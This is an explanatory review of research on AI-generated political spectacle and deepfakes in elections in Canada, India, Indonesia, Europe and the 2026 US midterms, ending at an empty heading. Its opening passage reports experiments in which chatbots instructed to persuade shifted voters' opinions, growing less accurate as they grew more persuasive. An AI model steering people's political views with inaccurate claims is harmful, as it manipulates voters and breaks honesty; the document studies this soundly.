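Conversations with AI chatbots have changed political opinions more, and for longer, than the clips have. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. A conversation with a chatbot told to persuade them moved opinions 41 to 52 percent further than a 200-word message from the same model, and in one experiment 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later. Chatbots did best when told to supply facts and evidence, though the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments during national elections. In the American one, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*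 (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a conversation raised support for a candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and worked better when it dealt with policy rather than personality. In Canada, a chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share intending to vote for him by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when it had to avoid facts. Conversations likely persuade more than clips because they last several minutes, answer the person's own objections and leave them with reasons they can remember, while a clip leaves little except a feeling. But the participants in these experiments agreed to talk to an AI that they knew would try to persuade them. Few voters will volunteer for that, whereas a clip takes seconds to watch and reaches people who didn't ask for it.

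### What the experiments leave out

Researchers have mostly asked whether people believe a clip, how they feel about the politician and, less often, whether they trust the media. The worry about spectacle depends on viewers changing their minds about which issues matter and giving the government's record less weight, but none of the clip experiments described here reports whether either happened.

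The studies also rarely measure votes. Schiff and colleagues included "I would vote for the politician" in their measure of support, but the politicians weren't running. Amacher and colleagues asked about a measure that didn't exist. Studies of chatbots came closer. Lin and colleagues asked Americans how they would vote if the election were that day, and talking to a chatbot raised the share choosing the candidate it supported, by 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments that recorded whether people actually signed a petition after talking to a chatbot.

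The most direct test, checking whether opinions of the economy predict approval less strongly among people who have just seen spectacle, would not be hard to run. Researchers would need to ask about the economy a few days before showing any videos, so that the question itself is no longer on people's minds, and to give the comparison group something unpolitical to watch. The analysis would fit

$$A = a + wR + cS + dSR + e$$

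where $A$ is approval of the government, $R$ is the earlier rating of the economy, and $S$ is 1 for people who saw the spectacle and 0 for everyone else. The weight on the economy is $w$ in the comparison group and $w + d$ among those who saw the spectacle, so the worry predicts a negative $d$. The term $c$ picks up any change in approval that has nothing to do with the economy, such as disgust at the video. Another group could watch the same joke as an ordinary cartoon, to show whether AI adds anything. Iyengar and colleagues made a similar comparison of weights with edited television news in 1981.

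Detecting a small change in how much the economy affects approval takes a large study. Suppose people rate both the economy and their approval from 0 to 100, ratings of the economy have a standard deviation of 30, and approval varies by about 25 points for other reasons. If approval normally rises by 0.60 points for each extra point on the economy rating, and spectacle cuts that by a tenth, to 0.54, researchers would need roughly 6,000 people in total to have a good chance of detecting the change. With 200 in each group, as in the von der Leyen experiment, they could reliably detect only a fall to about 0.37 or lower. Finding no change in a study that small would therefore be very weak evidence that spectacle has no effect.

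### From the laboratory to the feed

Participants in these experiments watch the clips they are assigned, and Weikmann and colleagues first made them prove that their sound was working. In a real feed, most people scroll past a clip or never see it. The Pelosi and Buma fakes did the most damage among the politicians' own supporters, who are probably the least likely to follow accounts that would post such clips.

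Experiments that make people watch a video also can't show whether it displaces other news, however many people take part, because participants can't choose the video over a report about hospital waiting times. A fairer test would put the spectacle in a feed and let people scroll. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) have shown that this is practical. To study Chinese propaganda, they built a realistic copy of the TikTok app, filled it with a random sample of real TikTok videos, and recruited more than 8,500 Americans to use it. With the same kind of app, researchers could add AI clips of politicians to some people's feeds and record how long everyone spent on videos about prices or health care.

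The damage to Pelosi and Buma in the laboratory also largely faded by the end of the week, so a single clip in June would do little to change a vote in November. A clip in the last few days of a campaign might still matter, and so might repetition. Americans who saw the Pelosi fake twice thought even worse of her, though they found it no more believable. If half of a clip's effect disappears every two days and an equally effective clip arrives every day, the total settles at about 3.4 times the effect of one clip. In practice, later clips would probably have less effect than the first, so the total would be lower.

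The 2021 fakes had visible glitches and used voice actors, and better versions would presumably fool more people. That matters much more for deepfakes meant to deceive than for a video that nobody is supposed to believe. People who now see AI clips every day may also react less to them than the 2021 participants did. The experiments measured what a fake does to its target, not to the politician who publishes it. Trump was both the publisher and the hero of the jet video, and YouGov found that most Americans reacted negatively when it showed them AI-generated videos. Researchers could tell viewers who posted a clip and easily measure whether the publisher gains or loses.

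## What influence has been measured in elections outside the United States?

Researchers in Canada, India, Indonesia and Europe have counted AI-generated content in recent elections, and some also measured how many people saw it. None estimated how many votes AI-generated spectacle changed.

### Canada: many images, few views

The most thorough count comes from the Canadian federal election of 28 April 2025. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) collected 187,778 posts with images about the election from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April, and checked each image with a program they had trained to recognise AI-generated pictures. They call every flagged image a deepfake, but these included memes, illustrations and pictures with an altered logo, so "AI images" is more accurate.

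The program flagged 5.9 percent of the images. The share was 7.9 percent on X, 3.3 percent on Reddit and 2.2 percent on Bluesky. These figures are more reliable than the American ones for campaign pictures and X posts, because this detector rarely mistakes a real picture for a fake. In a test on 1,220 images from the same sites, which the researchers had checked by hand, it correctly passed 99.2 percent of the real images and caught 77.9 percent of the AI ones. If $p$ is the true share of AI images, then

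$$0.779\,p + 0.008\,(1-p) = 0.059,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.066$. The true share was therefore probably a little higher than the reported one, whereas the same correction roughly halves the American estimate by Chen and colleagues.

AI images made up 9.2 percent of what right-leaning accounts posted and 3.9 percent of what left-leaning accounts posted. The gap is partly because almost all the right-leaning posts were on X, the site with the most AI images, while more than half of the left-leaning posts were on Bluesky. On X alone the shares were 9.7 and 6.5 percent, and on Bluesky the left-leaning share was slightly higher. If left-leaning posts had been spread across the three sites in the same way as right-leaning ones, the gap would have been about 3 points instead of 5.4. A language model estimated each author's politics from five recent posts and left more than a third of the posts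 unclassified.

In the study, AI images appeared in 7.9 percent of the image posts on X but received 0.5 percent of the views, so the average post with an ordinary image got roughly 17 times as many views as the average post with an AI image. Images that the researchers considered politically harmful received 0.1 percent of the views.

The study gives no separate total for spectacle. The researchers used another AI model to sort the flagged images by apparent purpose, so a mocking picture might count as "defamatory", a flattering one as "propaganda" and a satirical one as "benign". Of the images, 49.4 percent were benign or had nothing to do with politics. All flagged images together received 0.5 percent of views, or about 0.6 percent if the images the detector missed were equally unpopular, so spectacle can't have received more than that. Realistic fabricated pictures, which are closer to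 deception, got more views than most other political categories.

That is far too little attention to crowd out anything on X. But the study covered only still images, and the most famous American spectacle is now mostly video. It also left out reposts and couldn't count people who saw an AI image in a news report. Most of the accounts that posted many AI images had small followings, which probably explains much of the gap in views. A prime minister's AI posts would start with a much larger audience, and journalists would report them.

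### India: what people forwarded, and who they heard from

In India, much political material travels through WhatsApp, whose encryption prevents outsiders from seeing what people send. So for *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella asked some 400 people in three villages to donate data from their groups. The donations contained more than a million items from over 1,000 groups. Garimella manually checked the roughly 2,000 items that WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023 and found that fewer than a dozen were AI-generated. Tech Policy Press' *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections* reports a similar result, that 1 percent of 1,858 viral messages were AI-generated, from what seems to be the same project.

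The few AI items included both deception and spectacle. Some images falsely claimed to show a new railway station in Ayodhya. Others showed Hindu gods and men with enormous muscles, and one meme mocked Mahatma Gandhi's pacifism by showing him rushing spinning wheels to Gaza. Garimella attributes the low number to the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) already having people who made and forwarded content on a large scale. AI makes content easier to produce, but getting people to pass it on is harder.

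This count ended about six months before Indians began voting in April 2024, which seriously limits its use here. The volunteers were also not a representative sample, and Garimella couldn't tell whether any of the text was AI-written. Nemani and Garimella's *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models* describes a much larger collection from the election itself, with 5.5 million messages that 3,127 people in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, donated between April and September 2024. About 1 percent of the messages had gone viral. The study's main results concern topics, hate speech detection and overlap with television, so the share of AI content in the campaign remains an open question that this collection could help answer.

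One of its results bears on how spectacle might spread. Messages that matched stories from prime-time television news were far more likely to go viral than other messages. Television may have supplied the subjects that people forwarded, or both may have followed the same events. Either way, a researcher studying whether a leader's AI video reached Indian villages would have to look at the evening news as well as WhatsApp.

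Tech Policy Press reports that only 2 percent of the stories reviewed by Project Shakti, a fact-checking effort backed by Google, involved deepfakes or other AI-generated content. But fact-checkers look for false claims, so they would have passed over most friendly or openly comic AI material.

The largest Indian figure comes from Outlook India's *Manufacturing Reality*, which reports that campaigns made more than 50 million AI-generated calls with cloned voices of political leaders in the two months before the 2024 election. That is about one call for every 19 of India's roughly 970 million registered voters. The calls were more canvassing than spectacle, and the figure doesn't measure how many people listened or what they thought.

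Parties moved further towards spectacle in the 2025 Bihar state election. BOOM's *Loudspeakers to Language Models* (2025) describes AI-made comics and memes, including a version of two popular comic-book heroes made for the JD(U), the party of the state's chief minister. One campaigner estimated that his side's memes and animated ads reached nearly 70 million different people a month. That is close to the number of registered voters in Bihar, many of whom have no smartphone, so the estimate is probably either greatly inflated or includes many people who couldn't vote there.

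### Why the makers prefer obvious fakes

Interviews help explain why so much of this material isn't meant to deceive. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections. The 35 in Taiwan were "defenders", such as fact-checkers, officials and journalists. The 37 in India also included people who made political content for a living. Most interviewees had expected AI to be used mainly for deceptive attacks, but they saw relatively few. Daepp and colleagues sorted what the interviewees did see into four kinds.

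| | Viewers can tell that it is AI | The use of AI is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters the politician | "Soft fake", such as a prime minister shown with religious imagery | "Auth fake", such as a candidate's speech dubbed into another language with the candidate's consent |
| Attacks the politician | "Deep roast", such as two opposition leaders with their faces swapped into a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deepfake", such as a speech altered to include controversial remarks |

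Their definition of "deepfake" is narrower than the usual one, which also includes obvious fakes of real people. Most political spectacle belongs in the left-hand column.

Indian creators told the researchers that they made their use of AI obvious partly to protect themselves. Publishing a convincing fake of a rival risks a defamation case or a ruined reputation, and a cartoon can make the same point more safely. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said that viewers who understand the message "do not care whether the image is real". If creators generally think this way, legal pressure against deception may push them towards spectacle.

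The Taiwanese interviews are more relevant to public attention. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, described the flood of posts around major events as "crowding out" and compared it to an attack that overloads a website until real visitors can't get in. For example, after the government mistakenly translated an alert about a passing satellite as a missile warning, accounts posted many reworded versions of the same messages. Tang was describing coordinated, often anonymous accounts, which differ from a politician posting funny videos under his own name.

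Daepp and colleagues found participants through experts and personal recommendations, so the proportions in their sample don't represent either country. Consultants who sell persuasion also have a reason to say it works. Nobody measured whether the floods of posts in Taiwan reduced attention to other subjects.

### Indonesia: the cuddly grandfather

Prabowo Subianto, a former general, ran for president of Indonesia in 2024 after losing in 2014 and 2019. Global Voices' *Lessons from Indonesia's 2024 election* (2024) notes that he had faced accusations of human rights violations in East Timor and Papua. He has denied wrongdoing. He had campaigned as a fiery nationalist in his earlier races, but in 2024 his campaign used a chubby-cheeked cartoon of him, made with the image generator Midjourney, and called him *gemoy*, slang for cute and cuddly. Rappler reported that the cartoon appeared on sweatshirts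 and stickers, and that one young voter said she would vote for him because he was *gemoy*.

This is what Daepp and colleagues call a soft fake, and it deceived nobody about what it was. It is also a clear example of spectacle that could replace a candidate's record with a pleasant image. Prabowo won 58.6 percent of the vote, against 24.9 for Anies Baswedan and 16.5 for Ganjar Pranowo, according to Fulcrum's *Assessing Prabowo-Gibran's Victory*.

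The *gemoy* campaign certainly reached many Indonesians. Tapsell's *The great rebrand* cites surveys from a month before the vote in which 60 percent of respondents had heard of it and over 70 percent of those liked it, so at least 42 percent of the country knew of it and liked it. These surveys are much better evidence of exposure than Rappler's figure of 19 billion TikTok views for posts tagged #Prabowo, which covers everything under that tag and counts some people many times.

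Tapsell reports that 61.6 percent of daily TikTok users said they would probably vote for Prabowo, compared with 48 percent for television and 40 percent for X. But TikTok users tend to be young, and young voters favoured Prabowo, so his supporters may already have been on the app. The TikTok figure is also only 3 points above his share of the actual vote.

Prabowo had another big advantage in 2024. His running mate was Gibran Rakabuming Raka, the son of the popular president Joko Widodo, known as Jokowi, who had beaten him twice. Tapsell, who is very critical of the *gemoy* campaign, still considers Jokowi's support the most important factor. An exit poll allows a rough check. According to VOI's *Exit Poll Indicator*, 53.9 percent of Anies voters and 84.5 percent of Ganjar voters were satisfied with Jokowi's performance. Multiplying by each candidate's share of the vote, satisfied voters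 who chose someone other than Prabowo made up

$$0.249 \times 53.9 + 0.165 \times 84.5 \approx 27$$

percent of the electorate. Tapsell puts Jokowi's approval at around 80 percent. If that was also the figure on election day, about 53 of those 80 points went to Prabowo. He would then have won roughly 66 percent of satisfied voters but only 30 percent of the rest.

That 36-point gap shrinks to about 20 if approval was 75 percent instead, and some people may have approved of Jokowi because they liked Prabowo. Even so, it suggests that many Indonesians voted retrospectively, rewarding a government they liked by choosing the ticket that promised to continue it. Voters seem to have been holding the government accountable for its record. The avatar could have had more effect on whether they held Prabowo accountable for what he may have done in the 1990s. Comparing 2024 with his earlier defeats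 can't settle this, because he gained the avatar and Jokowi's support for the same election.

Voters' stated preferences also offer little evidence that the avatar influenced them. Fulcrum's *Indonesian Voters' Preferences in 2024*, published by the research institute ISEAS in Singapore, reported a December 2023 survey in which voters cared about strength, intelligence and independence but not cuteness. But people don't always know why they like a candidate, and few would tell an interviewer that a cartoon had persuaded them.

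ISEAS and an Indonesian polling company also questioned the same 1,919 people twice, just before the official campaign began in November 2023 and again between 2 and 9 February 2024, before the vote on 14 February. This is the best kind of data from any country discussed here because it shows who changed their mind. Before the campaign, respondents already rated their chance of voting for Prabowo at 6.8 out of 10 on average, against 5.6 for Ganjar and 5.4 for Anies. Fulcrum's *Indonesia's 2024 Presidential Election* reports that 602 respondents, or 31 percent, then changed their choice or made one for the first time. ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute (2024) estimated that about half of these swing voters ended up choosing Prabowo. Their views of the candidates' personalities and policies had also shifted.

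Half of the undecided voters is a large share in a race with three candidates, but it is less than the 58.6 percent Prabowo Subianto won overall. If the panel matched the country, he must have done better among people who had already decided, so the last ten weeks of the campaign probably didn't create his lead. The avatar may have influenced some people before the first interviews.

The researchers asked about two deepfakes but not about the avatar. *Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (Muhtadi and Wihardja, 2024) describes both deepfakes. One was fake audio of a party leader scolding Anies, the candidate he was backing. The other showed Prabowo giving a speech in Arabic, which would appeal to Muslim voters.

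| Share of all respondents | Had seen or heard it | Believed it was real |
|---|---|---|
| Party leader scolds Anies | 23.2% | 17.6% |
| Prabowo speaks Arabic | 18.6% | 28.2% |

The interviewers played both clips to everyone before asking, which is why more people believed the Arabic speech than had already seen it. People who had leaned towards Anies before the campaign were less likely to believe the clip that embarrassed him. Supporters of Anies and Ganjar were also less likely to believe the flattering clip of Prabowo, but that result could be due to chance.

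A real controversy reached many more people than either deepfake. Indonesia's constitutional court, whose chief justice was Gibran's uncle, had changed the rules in a way that allowed Gibran to run. In the survey, 48 percent had heard that nepotism influenced the ruling, but only 31 percent believed it, even though an ethics panel had removed the chief justice from that post over the case. People who leaned towards Prabowo were less likely to believe it. Distraction may explain why half the country hadn't heard the story, but not why many who had heard it didn't believe it. Party or personal loyalty is the more likely reason for their disbelief.

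Wihardja, Muhtadi and Sue-Ann (2026), in *Disinformation and Election Propaganda*, used the survey to study how such stories related to votes. Among swing voters, hearing more of the stories wasn't enough to move votes, but coming to believe prominent ones was. This supports the idea that exposure alone does little. But as in Lenz's work on priming, it is uncertain whether beliefs or votes changed first, because someone who has just switched to Prabowo has a new reason to stop believing bad things about him.

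Tapsell's strongest evidence that Prabowo escaped scrutiny has little to do with AI. Prabowo avoided interviews with Indonesian journalists who might have asked about his past, and was the only candidate who didn't answer a Human Rights Watch questionnaire. In the televised debates he offered few policies, praised his opponents and sometimes danced. His campaign may have spent up to 30 times as much as his rivals. With that much money and a refusal to answer difficult questions, he could probably have softened his image with ordinary cartoons instead of AI-generated ones. Fulcrum's *Indonesia's 2024 Presidential Campaigns* (2024) reports that voters, including young ones, relied most on traditional media and personal conversations.

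To learn whether the avatar protected Prabowo from the accusations about his past, researchers would have had to show it to a random half of a sample and then ask both halves about his past as well as his personality. The avatar might have made people forget the accusations or think they mattered less. Or it might only have amused people who were already going to vote for him.

### Counts of viral cases in Europe

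The European figures are mostly counts of incidents. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found 16 cases of viral AI-generated disinformation around the British general election in summer 2024 and 11 around that summer's French and European Parliament elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections*. TechInformed reported that an earlier count by the institute found signs of AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023.

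Such counts depend heavily on the rules for what to include. DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, searched 482 news articles about France from January to July 2024 and identified 14 AI cases, more than the Turing researchers found in the whole EU. DGAP covered a longer period and didn't require a case to go viral. Both lists omit material that no journalist or researcher noticed, and neither measures what share of political content was AI-made.

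The Turing researchers found no evidence that the cases meaningfully affected any result, but they had no measure of votes and so could not rule out an effect. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* (2024) reports that the people who saw the content mostly agreed with it already, which fits Simon and Altay's argument that AI content rarely reaches people whose minds it could change. The lists were also designed to catch deception, though according to Carter the institute did raise a concern about satire, because realistic parodies can carry misleading claims about an election.

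AI material has since become more common in British fact-checks. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, analysed 112 items that the fact-checking charity Full Fact investigated between January 2025 and March 2026. Confirmed or suspected AI content made up 24 percent of Full Fact's checks in that period, compared with 8 percent a year earlier. Politics featured in 71 of the items, and 22 items had at least a million views. Fact-checkers choose what to investigate, so the tripled share doesn't mean that AI content tripled. Full Fact concluded without qualification that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 cases.

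Thirty of the items were fake government announcements of new charges, fines or limits on personal freedom, such as a £15 "clean water levy", a £750 fine for heating a home after 9pm and a cap of two flights a year. Many imitated the voice of Keir Starmer, then prime minister. A voter who believed one of these would hold the government accountable for something it never did. The researchers judged that 66 of the 112 items had little or no potential to cause specific harm, in some cases because too few people believed them. They did not study an election or measure changes in votes.

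View counts can miss much of the attention a video receives. A fake video of the Conservative MP George Freeman announcing that he had defected to Reform UK got only about 2,000 views online, so the Canadian method would have recorded almost no exposure to it. But the media discussed it, and in December 2025 it came up at Prime Minister's Questions, where MPs have limited time to question the government about its record.

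### Slovakia, Romania and Argentina

People have made strong claims of influence about three other elections, but the evidence is much weaker. The concern in all three was deception or hidden promotion, so they are at most indirect evidence about spectacle.

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a fake recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a journalist about rigging the vote. Both denied that the conversation had happened, and fact-checkers found signs that AI had produced the recording. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's Smer by about 5 points, and many commentators called this the first election swung by a deepfake.

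Nobody measured how many voters heard the recording or changed their vote because of it. The exit polls that some people cited, which put Progressive Slovakia ahead, would already reflect any votes the recording changed, because pollsters conduct exit polls after people have voted. Smer had also led most polls earlier that year. The researchers Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued in 2024 that attention to the deepfake had obscured a longer history of distrust and of false claims by Slovak politicians.

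In Romania, the little-known nationalist Călin Georgescu won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024 with about 23 percent, after polls had given him far less. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, citing undeclared campaign funding and the non-transparent use of digital technology and artificial intelligence. Two days earlier, the president had declassified intelligence documents that described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, and a user who had paid €381,000 to people promoting Georgescu.

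These official findings concern coordination and secret money much more than AI-made content. Neither the court's ruling nor the documents include an estimate of how many votes the campaign won Georgescu. Romanian journalists later reported that the tax authority had traced one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival that said it had paid for something else. Georgescu's rise is a good reason to take TikTok seriously, but it doesn't show that AI images or videos can decide an election.

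On the eve of the Buenos Aires city election of 18 May 2025, accounts friendly to Argentina's president, Javier Milei, spread a fake video in which the former president Mauricio Macri withdrew his own party's candidate and endorsed Milei's spokesman, Manuel Adorni. The city's electoral court ordered X to remove it. Adorni won with about 30 percent of the vote, and Macri's candidate came third with about 16. The court's order confirms that the video was fake, but it isn't evidence of how many of Macri's voters believed it. Macri's party finished about 14 points behind, so it probably lost for other reasons as well.

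| Country | What researchers or officials measured | Main finding | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2025 | AI images in 187,778 election posts, and their views on X | 5.9% of images, but 0.5% of views on X | Six days; no video or news coverage; no measure of votes |
| India, 2023 | About 2,000 viral WhatsApp items | Fewer than a dozen were AI-made | Ended months before the election; volunteers from three villages |
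| Taiwan and India, 2023–24 | Interviews with 72 people who made or monitored content | Indian creators often made AI use obvious on purpose | Describes motives, not effects on voters |
| Indonesia, 2023–24 | Surveys on the avatar; two rounds of interviews about votes and two deepfakes | 60% knew of the *gemoy* campaign; about a fifth had come across each deepfake | Nobody tested the avatar's effect on votes |
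| UK, France and EU, 2024 | Viral cases of AI disinformation | 16 in the UK, 11 in France and the EU combined | Misses most spectacle; no share of content or votes |
| UK, 2025–26 | 112 fact-checked items | AI share of fact-checks rose from 8% to 24% | Not a random sample; AI use often uncertain |
| Slovakia, 2023 | Fact-checks of one recording | Signs of AI-made audio | Unknown audience and effect |
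| Romania, 2024 | Court ruling and intelligence documents | Undeclared funding and coordinated accounts | No estimate of votes; little about AI content |
| Argentina, 2025 | Electoral court order on one video | Court ordered X to remove a fake | Unknown number of believers |

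## Did AI-generated spectacle protect the governing party in the 2026 US midterms?

Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress before the election of 3 November 2026, and they lost both houses. Democrats won at least 260 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives, with two Louisiana runoffs still to come in early December. They gained nine seats in the Senate, giving them 54 to the Republicans' 44, and the two independents usually side with the Democrats. Democrats won the national House vote by 56.3 percent to 42.1, the widest margin for either party since 1974. Republicans had won it by 2.6 points two years earlier.

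Republicans lost the midterms after using far more AI than Democrats. Republican-affiliated groups bought about nine-tenths of the AI advertising that Deck reported, and Trump had been posting AI images heavily since May. If spectacle protected the governing party, it didn't protect it enough to keep either majority. Without it, Republicans might have lost by more or by less.

### What voters said they were voting on

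In an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about 4 in 10 named the economy as the country's most important issue, about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, and most were worried about petrol and grocery prices (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). A month earlier, the economy had also ranked first among voters of both parties (Hartig, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026).

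Those surveys offered a list of issues, which can influence people's answers. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026) describes a July survey in which registered voters said in their own words what they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about. Twenty-nine percent named an economic issue, 9 percent government ethics and reform, 7 percent immigration and 4 percent Trump. After two months of intense AI posting by the president, few voters named him as the topic they most wanted to hear about, and prices were still the main subject.

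These answers count against the idea that spectacle pushed the economy out of voters' minds, but they don't show how much the economy influenced anyone's vote. Many people may have voted mainly against Trump. In an early version of NBC News' exit poll, 43 percent had done so (Rhodes, *Donald Trump Draws 43% Opposition in Midterm Exit Polls*, 2026), compared with 38 percent in the 2018 exit poll. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by him. That could reflect his record, his style or both.

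### Why the result says little by itself

The president's party lost House seats in 18 of the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022, nearly all of them before generative AI existed. In 2026 Republicans also had to defend an unpopular war and faced rising concern about inflation. They would almost certainly have lost ground without any AI videos.

Comparing campaigns that used AI with campaigns that didn't can also mislead, because campaigns in trouble have more reason to gamble. Andrew Cuomo was well behind in the polls for mayor of New York in 2025 when he ran AI ads against Zohran Mamdani, and he lost. Cost may push the same way. An advertising executive told The Washington Times (2026) that a television spot that once cost $10,000 to $15,000 can now cost as little as $50, which should appeal most to campaigns short of money. (Gueorguieva and colleagues found that funding made little difference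 to AI use, but they left out video.)

Suppose AI ads add 1 point to a candidate's vote share, and the candidates who use them start 5 points behind those who don't. The AI users will finish 4 points behind on average, and a simple comparison will make the ads look harmful.

### Comparing the result with a forecast

A better approach is to estimate how well the governing party should have done based on factors other than AI, then compare that estimate with its actual result. A rough version needs only the president's approval among voters, as measured by exit polls, and the national House vote.

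| Midterm | President | Approval among voters | Expected margin for president's party | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Bush | 43% | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| 2010 | Obama | 44% | −6.4 | −6.8 |
| 2014 | Obama | 44% | −6.4 | −5.7 |
| 2018 | Trump | 45% | −4.8 | −8.6 |
| 2022 | Biden | 44% | −6.4 | −2.8 |
| 2026 | Trump | 38% (early figure) | −16.0 | −14.2 |

Across the five midterms from 2006 to 2022, approval averaged 44 percent and the president's party lost the House vote by an average of 6.4 points. Approval varied too little in those years to show how much each point of it matters, so the calculation needs an assumption. If nine in ten people who approve of the president vote for the president's party, and one in ten of everyone else does, then losing one point of approval costs the party 0.8 points and gives its opponents 0.8, a change of 1.6 in the margin. The expected margin at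 approval $A$ is therefore

$$\hat{m} = -6.4 + 1.6\,(A - 44).$$

With approval at 38 percent, Republicans were expected to lose by 16 points. They lost by 14.2, about 2 points less.

That is not evidence that AI-generated spectacle protected Republicans. The same formula was off by almost 4 points in both 2018 and 2022, in opposite directions, and AI video had nothing to do with either error. The 2026 approval figure is also uncertain, because it comes from a secondhand report of an early exit poll, and pollsters adjust exit polls as votes come in. If approval was actually 40 percent, the expected loss falls to 12.8 points and Republicans did slightly worse than expected.

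Even with better data, the formula would also miss any effect that spectacle has on votes by changing approval. If Trump's videos led some voters to approve of him for his fighting spirit despite the economy, the forecast would already include that higher approval, and the videos would appear to have had no effect. The same would happen if the videos disgusted people and lowered his approval. The formula could still detect effects that bypass approval, such as votes a Democratic candidate loses because a video mocked them.

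Researchers would need a second forecast that uses only things memes can't change, such as inflation, income growth and the number of seats each party has to defend. If Republicans did better than this forecast but no better than the one that includes approval, something had kept the president's approval up, and spectacle would be one possible cause among several. Economic forecasts of midterms are less accurate than those that include approval, so only a large effect would be detectable. Votes are a safer measure than seats, because several states redrew their districts in 2025 and 2026.

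In the month after the election, nobody appears to have published a comparison of this kind that considers AI content.

### Comparing races

Individual races offer more data than a single national result. For each race, a researcher could estimate an expected margin from the area's 2024 vote, the national swing, whether an incumbent was running and how much each side spent. The researcher could then match races with heavy AI advertising to similar ones with little or none, and see which did better against expectations. Matching on analysts' spring ratings, made before most of the AI ads appeared, would help account for campaigns that turned to AI because they were losing.

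With only 40 races in each group, and results that typically miss expectations by 4 points, the comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 2.5 points or more. If an AI ad in a Senate race ran heavily in only one of two adjacent television markets, researchers could learn more from the same ads by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of the market boundary. Voters in those counties choose between the same candidates and often live in similar places.

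Comparisons between races can test only the effect of advertising. Trump's own posts reached the whole country through the news, so any effect they had would cancel out in the comparison.

### Were voters still judging the economy?

Accountability can weaken even when the governing party loses heavily. The test is still how closely people's ratings of the economy predicted their votes.

*How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) describes Republican ads in Ohio that showed an AI version of Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate, as an unwelcome guest at a birthday party who eats the leftover cake. Brown beat the sitting Republican senator, Jon Husted, and the exit poll published by CBS News (2026) shows him far ahead among people who rated the economy badly. So in at least one state with AI attack ads, voters who were unhappy with the economy still tended to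 vote against the governing party. The link may be partly circular, since Democrats tend to rate the economy badly under a Republican president whatever its condition.

The useful measure is how much the link between voters' views of the economy and their votes has changed. Suppose Republicans won 85 percent of voters who thought the economy was doing well and 20 percent of those who thought it was doing badly, a gap of 65 points. If spectacle made people judge less by results, that gap should have narrowed more since the last midterm in states with heavy AI advertising than elsewhere. If 20,000 of the 80,000 voters in a survey as large as the AP's lived in those states, and 70 percent of voters rated the economy badly, the survey could detect a difference of about 2 points between the gaps in the two groups of states. In practice the uncertainty would be larger, because states differ in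 many ways besides their ads.

### Texas

The Senate race in Texas looks like the clearest failure of AI spectacle. Outside groups, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee and the Republican nominee, Ken Paxton, all used AI versions of the Democrat, James Talarico, but Talarico won.

But the national swing could explain that result even if the ads had no effect. Trump won Texas by 13.7 points in 2024 and the national vote by 1.5. If Texas had moved as far as the country did between that vote and the 2026 House vote, a Democrat would have won the state by about 2 points. The Republican Ted Cruz won his 2024 Senate race there by 8.5 points, and applying the swing in the House vote to that margin gives a Democratic win of about 8. Both baselines are reasonable, but their results differ by 6 points, which is probably much more than the AI ads could have shifted the margin in either direction.

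Paxton was also an unusual candidate. The Texas House had impeached him in 2023, although the state Senate acquitted him, and his personal life was an issue in the Republican primary. Paxton ran an AI ad showing his opponent, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett, and Cornyn's team responded with one showing Paxton partying with alleged mistresses at a "Love Shack". Because both candidates used AI ads, Paxton's victory over Cornyn doesn't show whether the ads work.

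The race does show how an AI attack can change what a campaign talks about. In one ad, Talarico walks through a warehouse full of television sets playing the attacks on him and denies their claims one at a time. Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, quotes him saying that "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". Talarico spent paid airtime on whether he supports surgery for children that he could have spent on the cost of living, a small, visible case of crowding out. He also used the attack ads as evidence against Paxton's honesty. Another of his ads, which accused Paxton of "selling off Texas" for data centers, ended with a notice that humans had made it.

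Paxton's ad about God and gender drew on things Talarico had really said but changed some of the wording and dropped some of the context, according to *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026). Voters could legitimately care about the real remarks. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to use the real quotes on their own.

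### Kentucky

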